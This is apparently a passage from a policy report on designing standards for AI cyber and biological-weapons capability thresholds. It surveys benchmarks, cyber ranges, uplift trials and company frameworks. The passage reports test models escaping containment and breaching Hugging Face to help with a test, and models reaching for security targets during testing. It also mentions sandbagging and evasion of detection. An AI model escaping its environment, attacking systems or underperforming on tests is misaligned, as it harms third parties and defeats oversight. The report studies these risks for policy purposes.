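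Tests on known flaws in real software come closer to an attacker's work. Testers pick a flaw that the software's owner has already fixed and ask the model for a working exploit against the old version. The Firefox test worked this way, and Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks. They say this was a main reason Anthropic decided not to release the model generally.

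Known flaws have the same weakness as set problems, since they may appear in a model's training data. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100 per cent. OpenAI suspected that the training data had included these flaws, and built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on that version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze.

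Memorisation probably explains part of that drop, though the newer flaws may simply be harder. Either way, a developer could report a perfect or a middling score for the same ability, depending on the age of the flaws. A standard that uses this kind of test should accept only flaws that became public after the model's training data ends, so the test would need new flaws for almost every new model.

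### Flaws that nobody knew about

When Mythos Preview had become too good for most of their older tests, Anthropic's researchers began testing it on zero-days, which are flaws nobody has found yet and so the model can't have memorised. They gave copies of the model real software, no internet access and a short instruction to look for a security flaw. Another copy screened the reports, and human specialists checked the most serious ones before Anthropic told the software's owners.

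Carlini and colleagues report thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Human specialists reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases, and came within one level in 98 per cent. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

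This is the most realistic evidence on flaw-finding, but it would be hard to write into a standard. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so testers can count discoveries but can't calculate what share the model found. The count also depends on how much the testers spend and which programs they choose. Outsiders can't check most of the results for months, because over 99 per cent of the flaws were unrepaired when Anthropic published. The company released cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which will let readers confirm later that it had those findings in April.

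Anthropic's crash test avoids some of these problems by fixing the number of attempts. The researchers ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst result on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Another laboratory could try to reproduce this result, and a regulator could set a threshold on the same scale.

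### Simulated networks

An attacker can rarely reach their goal by exploiting a flaw in just one program, so evaluators test whole intrusions on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with computers, services and weaknesses. The British institute's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the path, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

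The institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a standard must require testers to examine the version that the developer will release, or to retest when it changes. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed there because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment. Its failure gave the institute little information about whether it could attack a power plant, since failing an early step in any test made of consecutive steps can leave later abilities untested.

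CAISI also used "The Last Ones" in a joint evaluation of the Chinese open model Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished one attempt in ten, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, where the American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

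NIST published that evaluation in July, a month after the National Cyber Director reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on advanced models. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or the instruction may have been narrower than reported.

Both institutes caution that "The Last Ones" is easier than a real network. Its builders put in a route for the attacker to find. It has no defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The British institute concluded from its April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them.

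### The newest models

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security controls and no planted route through it. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

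That is a large advance on eight months earlier, when 3 in 10 attempts succeeded against a much weaker network. It also removes the objection that the model merely followed a path someone had laid out for it. However, Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the simulated network.

Ranges without a security team don't measure how well a model evades detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. Astra averaged 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. On evading detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. If that pattern holds, models have been improving fastest at the skills ranges measure and slowest at evading detection. A standard should require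 at least one range with active monitoring, and count an attack as successful only if the model finishes before the defenders would have stopped it.

In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes them as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on nearly all the cyber tests in the card, including ExploitBench and the Firefox test. In November, it replaced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

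### Trials with people

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and woke to a complete, working exploit. This is an anecdote, and they don't report how many engineers tried or how many failed to get an exploit. An engineer at an AI company, with the company's own tools, is also not a typical beginner.

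A controlled trial would measure uplift directly by giving novices the same goal on a practice network and letting only some of them use the model. It could also reveal obstacles that automated tests miss, such as novices failing to recognise a working answer. But trials take a long time, and volunteers in a laboratory may give up sooner than criminals who expect to be paid.

Reviewers learn less from a novice trial as models become more autonomous. If a model can complete an intrusion after one paragraph of instructions, the user's skill makes little difference, although the user still needs access to the model and a way past its safeguards. Reviewers could therefore test the model unaided first. If it exceeds the threshold on its own, they would learn little more from a novice trial. The trial becomes important if the model falls short, because a person may be able to supply what it lacks.

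### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used library of AI models and software. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of the live systems that serve Hugging Face's users. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that two models took part, one of them unreleased, and that they were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test.

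The breach helps answer whether results from simulations carry over to real networks, since Hugging Face's network wasn't built to be broken into. But a single case doesn't give a success rate, and Hugging Face's defences may have been weaker than a bank's. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes a similar claim about detection. These claims may well be true, but OpenAI is judging its own safeguards after the event.

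Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, so a threshold that measures only how much a model helps a malicious person would miss this harm. A standard also has to measure whether a model stays within its instructions. OpenAI now tests this by giving models very hard hacking tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems as tempting targets. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, although a model could behave well only because it recognises the test.

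The US framework's timing is also a problem, because the damage happened during internal testing and a review shortly before launch can't prevent an accident that happens months earlier. After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to isolate its systems better. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

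### What the company thresholds require

The three leading American developers have each had to decide which level of ability calls for more protection. OpenAI's wording below for its Critical level comes from *Path to Astra*, and its wording for the High level comes from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's wording comes from its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate.

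| Company and level | Wording | What testers can measure | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Whether the model automates particular stages of an attack | Which bottlenecks matter |
| OpenAI, Critical (exploits) | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention | Working exploits, and whether anyone helped | "Many", "hardened" and "critical" |
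| OpenAI, Critical (whole attacks) | "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Whether the attack reaches its goal | "Novel" and "hardened" |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Attackers' success or costs with and without the model | The harm that would follow |
| Anthropic, under investigation | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Whether the model automates an attack | "Significantly" and "sophisticated" |

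Anthropic may still have no formal threshold for cyber capability. According to the chapter list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the November system card covers cyber tests in a separate chapter from tests against the Responsible Scaling Policy. Even where the policy sets thresholds, such as for biological threats, Mowshowitz thinks the decisions are "a function of vibes", because the scores rise a little with each model and the company then decides whether they have risen enough. Mowshowitz agrees with most of the decisions but wants to know what score would have led to a different one.

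Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to measuring harm, which is what a regulator ultimately cares about, but it is also the hardest to test. A trial can show that attackers work twice as fast with a model. Calculating the expected harm also requires estimates of how many attackers would use the model, whom they would target, and how much damage they would do.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is the most concrete, but the Astra decision shows how much judgement is still needed to apply it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a working attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It had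 also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

Irregular reported that the same model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, because "hardened" can describe either a browser with its protections on or a monitored company network. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a government reviewer with both reports and OpenAI's definition could justify either decision.

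A regulator could remove most of this uncertainty by naming the targets. For example, a model might meet the threshold if it can exploit, unaided, at least 5 of 20 flaws in listed browsers and operating systems. The flaws would all have become public after the model's training data ends, every standard protection would be switched on, and each attempt would have a fixed budget. These numbers are only illustrative, and a real standard would also have to set the number of attempts. Experts would still need judgement to choose the list, but they would choose it once, in advance, and every developer would face the same test.

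### Ability, or the balance between attack and defence?

Barring the release of any model that crossed a threshold would have the wrong effect, even if the threshold were perfectly measurable, because the hospitals and utilities that the order is meant to help would lose the model too. Anthropic stresses the value to defenders in presenting Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies must weigh this value when they assess cyber risk. The Forum's members profit from releasing models, but the point is still valid.

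Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 show the limits of testing capability alone. Both products use the same underlying model, so they would get identical scores with safeguards off. They still pose different risks, because one refuses many requests that the other accepts. A capability threshold can show that both need safeguards, but not which is fit for sale to the public.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra safety checks may slow or stop legitimate security work. During the July breach, Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own computers to help counter the attack, according to TechCentral.ie. Running a model locally lets defenders keep sensitive evidence in-house and avoid relying on another company's filters, which may block any request that contains attack code.

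One response is to set different thresholds for different abilities. Finding flaws helps attackers and defenders about equally. Writing exploits helps attackers more, although defenders also use exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. Evading detection mostly helps attackers, although companies also hire specialists to do it when testing their defences. A standard could therefore allow a high score for finding flaws but only a much lower one for evasion. Mythos Preview would have done badly under such a rule, while Opus 4.6 would have done well because it was poor at exploiting flaws, though good at finding and fixing them.

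But developers may not be able to build models with the safer profile on purpose. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute its offensive abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at repairing flaws.

A more ambitious approach would base the threshold on how much a release helps attackers compared with defenders. Suppose attackers using Tern, the fictional model from earlier, could find 100 flaws in a water utility's software, 20 of which they can already find with older models. If the utility gets Tern three months early and repairs 70 of the other 80, a general release exposes 10 additional flaws. If it repairs only 10, the release exposes 70. Tern has the same ability in both cases, so a threshold based on ability would give the same result.

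Language models may eventually help defenders more than attackers. Carlini and colleagues compare them to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Security experts once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers have since become a standard tool for defenders. A software owner can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders too in the long run, but accept that attackers could have the advantage for a while if developers release models carelessly.

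The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds crashes, which a skilled person must then turn into attacks. Mythos Preview can do both, so attackers no longer lose time on the second step while defenders prepare a fix.

Spending may also decide whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays an argument by Drew Breunig, who noticed that Mythos Preview did better in the British tests the more computation the institute paid for. If that continues, defenders have to spend more on finding flaws in a system than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A large bank can afford this, but a rural hospital probably can't, and it may run old equipment that nobody updates. Defenders could therefore have the advantage in the economy as a whole, while attackers have it against the organisations that the order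 names.

The time owners have to repair flaws also matters. Anthropic plans to publish the details of each flaw within 135 days (about four and a half months) of reporting it to the owner. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, the best open model of June 2026, performed about as well on the institute's narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which dated from February. If open models stay only four months behind, an owner who takes the full 135 days could still be working on a repair when anyone can download a model able to find the flaw. The lag may be longer for the most dangerous abilities, since Kimi K3 never achieved an outcome on ExploitBench that the best American models achieved for about half the flaws.

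The balance between attackers and defenders matters more than a model's ability to carry out attacks, but reviewers can't measure that balance well enough to use it as the threshold. Attackers don't report what they can already do. The speed of repairs depends on thousands of organisations the developer doesn't control, so a company could not work out in advance whether its model would pass. The result could also change after release without any change to the model. A threshold based on the model's ability avoids these problems, and a laboratory can test for it within 30 days.

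Officials should probably use a model's capability to decide when it needs safeguards and limited access, and evidence about the balance between offence and defence to decide how long the limits last. They could track how many of the serious flaws the model found now have patches installed, and how far open models lag behind it. If most of the patches are installed, keeping the model from the public achieves little. If open models are about to catch up and hospitals are still exposed, getting the model to the hospitals is more urgent.

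## What should a standard for biological-weapons capability measure?

Every test of a model's biological-weapons capability is a proxy, because making a weapon to see whether the model helps would be illegal and could start the outbreak testers want to prevent. Testers ask the model hard questions, have people write plans with its help, or have volunteers do harmless laboratory work that calls for similar skills. They can measure hacking ability more directly by letting the model attack a practice network.

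The most realistic of these tests are also slow. The largest public laboratory trial in biology took eight weeks, longer than the 30-day government review, whereas a model can finish a cyber range in hours. Officials writing a biological standard need to decide what they want to know before choosing a proxy to measure it.

### Whose ability, at which stage, and how much harm?

Novices far outnumber trained scientists but have much more to learn. A trained scientist already has most of the skill, so a little help might be enough, and it would be a different kind of help, such as ideas for new designs. A trial in which novices gain nothing from a model is therefore weak evidence about whether scientists would.

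The cases Anthropic reported in September 2026 are a reason not to write a standard for amateurs alone. Many researchers and policymakers concentrate on non-experts, as Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) observe in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, but the people Anthropic reported blocking were scientists. They had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. The cases don't show how much Claude helped, and research that could support a weapon often has a legitimate purpose.

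A standard also has to specify which stages of an attack to test. Broadly, a person would have to plan, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and use the result. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a one-in-ten chance of success at each stage, independent of the others. The chance of getting through all four is 1 in 10,000. A model that doubles the chance at one stage raises the total to 2 in 10,000, and one that doubles it at every stage raises it to 16 in 10,000. Testers who examine a single stage could therefore miss most of the effect. They could also overstate it, because the total stays near zero if there is another stage where the person has no skill and the model doesn't help.

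The choice of baseline is the same as for cyber uplift, but success is rare in this field, so ratios and differences between success rates can give opposite impressions. A model that raises novices' success rate from 1 to 2 per cent and one that raises it from 30 to 60 per cent both double it, but the second produces 30 times as many additional successes.

Finally, a standard would need to specify the scale of harm it covers. A contagious disease could kill millions, while California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. A standard written for the smaller harm would restrict more models, because there are more ways to cause it and some of them take less skill.

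### How the companies have chosen

The three leading American developers answer these questions differently. The wording below is the version METR collected in December 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set joint thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and OpenAI sets joint thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

| Company and level | Whose ability | Stage | Baseline | Scale of harm |
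|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model working without people | Developing a new threat, or the whole engineering cycle | Not stated | "Highly dangerous", for new threats by experts |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Creating or obtaining weapons, and deploying them | Not stated | Not stated |
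| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Developing weapons | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Uplift Level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Reference scenarios covering development, preparation or execution | No generative AI | "Severe" |

The same evidence could show that a model exceeds one company's threshold without settling whether it exceeds another's. If a trial showed that novices could produce a biological weapon with a model's help but not use it, the result would bear directly on OpenAI's High level, which covers only creation. Anthropic's CBRN-3 also requires deployment. Google DeepMind's reviewers would also have to estimate the expected harm.

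None of the five levels contains a number. Meta's policy comes closer to being testable. In one of its scenarios, small groups of low or moderate skill "can consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols". ("Wet-lab" work is hands-on work with living or chemical materials.) A laboratory trial could test this almost directly once Meta specified what success rate counts as "consistently".

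### Expert-level questions

The cheapest proxy is a written exam. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions on practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments, and 172 of them require the model to interpret an image. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

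In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the exam, against 21.6 per cent for experts. Astra also scored about 61 per cent on a newer version that makes it harder to guess answers by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its result.

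These scores show that a model knows a great deal about virology, but the comparison with experts is easy to misread because the exam leaves out much of what makes virologists capable. The virologists who scored 21.6 per cent can run experiments, while Astra would need a person or a robotic laboratory to carry them out.

Biology benchmarks, like cybersecurity ones, become less useful as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They found that many questions no longer separate models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more to real-world risk. An average over all the questions would hide those gains, so a standard should set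 its threshold on the hard questions and replace questions as models master them.

### Written work with and without a model

Trials of written work measure how much a model helps a human user, and early ones found little benefit. In a 2024 exercise, RAND had teams plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant.

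Later results are much stronger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of written or computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

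The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so a trial with novices can understate how much a model would help someone who knows how to use it.

Models also help trained people. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates did a task about planning a catastrophe, and they earned 64% of the available marks with a model and 37% without one. The graders considered none of the plans fully viable. A standard therefore has to specify whether it counts partial credit or only complete, workable plans.

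### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial by the research organisation Active Site, which tested whether this help carries over to the laboratory. Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, which is close to the baselines in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

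Over eight weeks, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that simulated the laboratory work of producing a virus, but the virus they were asked to produce was harmless. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). So few succeeded in either group that the trial would probably have failed to detect even a doubling of the odds of success.

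On most secondary measures, people with models did better than those without. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Across the four main tasks, a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range therefore includes both a reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling.

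The trial covers only one of the four broad stages. The volunteers did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

A panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had expected a much larger effect, forecasting that 12 per cent would succeed without models and 27 per cent with them. If a future repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift, forecasters would associate it with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

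A regulator could use such an estimate to set a threshold, by choosing the largest acceptable increase in outbreak risk and working back to the corresponding trial result. This would connect a measurable quantity to the harm that matters. But the forecasters' predictions for an eight-week trial were far off, and nobody can run a trial to check their outbreak estimate.

### Why the exam and the laboratory disagree

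A fourfold gain on written tasks can be consistent with no clear gain in the laboratory, partly because people learn to handle living cells by practising and by watching others. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. Experts write the exam questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, but a novice may not know which facts are relevant, or notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, 40 per cent of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, and heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

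The models also made mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the volunteers' notebooks and conversations. In one task, volunteers had to choose materials and a method before they began, which they could do entirely on paper. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but the re-examination found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 20 per cent of those who requested materials but 41 per cent of those with a workable approach.

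Bad advice therefore caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the 2025 models were much less reliable when the user's question was poor. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable approach and 41 per cent had still succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose a workable approach may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it suggests that a repeat with current models would find a larger effect than the 2025 trial did, at least on that task.

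Researchers disagree about how much of the barrier would remain. Jia and colleagues, who also work at SecureBio, argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site results partly support this, since more than half of the volunteers without models taught themselves to grow cells. Yet only about one in 17 of all the volunteers completed the three central tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. Inexperience kept most of them from succeeding within eight weeks, but a determined person could practise for longer.

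### When a company cannot rule the danger out

Models score well on exams, but the laboratory evidence is doubtful, so several companies apply safeguards as a precaution when they can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic did this first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse and theft. It had not concluded that the model met its threshold for help to people with basic technical training, but, unlike with earlier models, it couldn't rule this out.

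OpenAI followed in July with *ChatGPT agent*, the safety report for a product that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help but would treat the product as High in biology anyway. *GPT-5 System Card* announces the same decision for that model's reasoning version. By November 2026 OpenAI was using firmer wording, saying it had "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol meet the High threshold, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

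Requiring safeguards when a company cannot rule out dangerous capability makes sense because unnecessary safeguards inconvenience biologists, while missing ones could contribute to a catastrophe. But whether a company can rule out the danger depends on how thoroughly it tests. A company that tests carelessly might get a low score and declare the danger excluded, while one that tests thoroughly might never feel sure.

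A government standard could remove much of this discretion by stating which test result rules out the danger. Exams suit this purpose because a model that does badly on hard virology questions, even with its safeguards off and experts prompting it, is unlikely to help a novice much in the laboratory. A model with a high score would count as above the threshold unless a laboratory trial showed otherwise. Officials could also run such a trial about once a year with the best models available to check that the exam's cutoff score was still right.

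A low score is evidence of low capability only if the model performed as well as it could. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and its results on the tests for the High level fell slightly.

### What the newest tests add

The leading models now exceed the lower thresholds, so the harder decisions concern the upper ones, which involve experts and new threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical levels. Mowshowitz thinks the results show slight progress towards Critical but doubts, without being confident, that the models belong at that level.

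Several of the tests are new, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces their descriptions. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test draws on 21 results that seven academics have not yet shared publicly, so the model can't have memorised them. A search for unknown software flaws has the same advantage.

In another test, Sequitur Research had Astra run several weeks of laboratory work in simulation, on harmless organisms and without human help after the start. The test is directly relevant to OpenAI's Critical level, which partly concerns a model that completes the whole cycle without people. But OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result, so reviewers could agree on the score without knowing how to act on it.

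OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. They judged it weak at combining known concepts into new threats. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. Two people's judgment is thin evidence, and outsiders can't examine their reasoning, but it is more direct evidence about the Critical threshold than any exam result.

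SecureBio's independent tests also found no sudden jump. Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test and improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on two others. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after getting access, which is enough time for exams and computer-based tasks.

### Biology under an order about cyber capability

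Executive Order 14409 may incidentally bring many biologically capable models into review, because the leading general models are strong in both biology and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, is also at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. If the National Security Agency designates such a model for its hacking ability, the order does not bar officials from testing its biological capabilities too.

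CAISI tests models for biological risk under voluntary agreements that don't define a failing result, and the order sets no biological threshold. If testing found a worrying capability, officials could ask the developer for stronger safeguards or turn to other legal powers, as they did in June. They would have to decide case by case how much help a model can give toward a biological weapon before the risk is unacceptable.

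The order's main remedy, early access for trusted partners, also works poorly for biology. A utility can install a patch in days, but nobody can protect a population against a new disease that quickly. Anthropic (2026) points out in its *Advanced AI Framework* that stockpiles, disease surveillance and the capacity to respond take years to build, so a head start of a few weeks would achieve little. It would be more useful to require strong safeguards and vetting of the people who get fuller access, for as long as the capability remains hard to find elsewhere.

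Under Anthropic's framework, published the same month as the order, developers would have to test for four risks, including biological weapons. Such a rule would apply to Anthropic itself and its largest competitors.

### Specialised biological models

The field includes specialized models as well as general ones. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 AI models in biology and classes 72 as notable. The two largest categories design proteins and small molecules, mostly for purposes such as medicine. Such a model may take in one molecular structure and produce another, but be unable to answer a question in English. A virology exam would therefore not measure what its designs could do.

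A compute trigger would also miss many models trained mainly on biological sequences, since they usually take far less computation to train than a frontier language model. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, therefore set a separate reporting threshold for these models of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its threshold for general models.

Specialised models used to be of little use to anyone but specialists, but that is changing because general models can now operate them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how a general model might help a user choose a tool, run it and interpret the output. Such help would reduce the expertise that existing tools require, even if the general model did nothing to advance biology. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI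 agents can increasingly carry out some design work on their own, and let experts test far more designs than before. The reduced need for expertise matters for a threshold about novices, while the ability to test more designs matters for one about scientists.

Some developers already treat these models separately. In October, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for a life-sciences model, with its own biological tests and a trust-based access system. The order's cyber trigger could easily miss a model like this.

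A separate criterion therefore seems necessary, but it should be narrow. Reviewing all 1,196 models would waste effort on tools that pose no danger, many of them from university groups that could not afford a long review. Officials could select only models that perform functions on a short list experts consider dangerous, and assess how much each model improves on the tools trained scientists already have. They should also test each leading general model with existing specialised tools attached, because someone intent on misuse could use the two together.

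Controlling only the specialised tools may not work for long. SecureBio tested whether Astra, with its safeguards removed, could rebuild published biological AI tools from their papers. Astra's versions performed between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent as well as the originals. If a capable agent can rebuild a tool from its paper, restricting downloads of the original will only hold back people who don't have such an agent.

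## How much testing would it take to say that a model passes?

Testers see only a sample of what a model can do, so a review can clear a dangerous model (a false clearance) or hold back a model that was safe enough to release (a false alarm). With a fixed amount of testing, a stricter pass mark gives fewer false clearances but more false alarms. A standard has to specify an acceptable rate for each error, and Executive Order 14409 gives neither.

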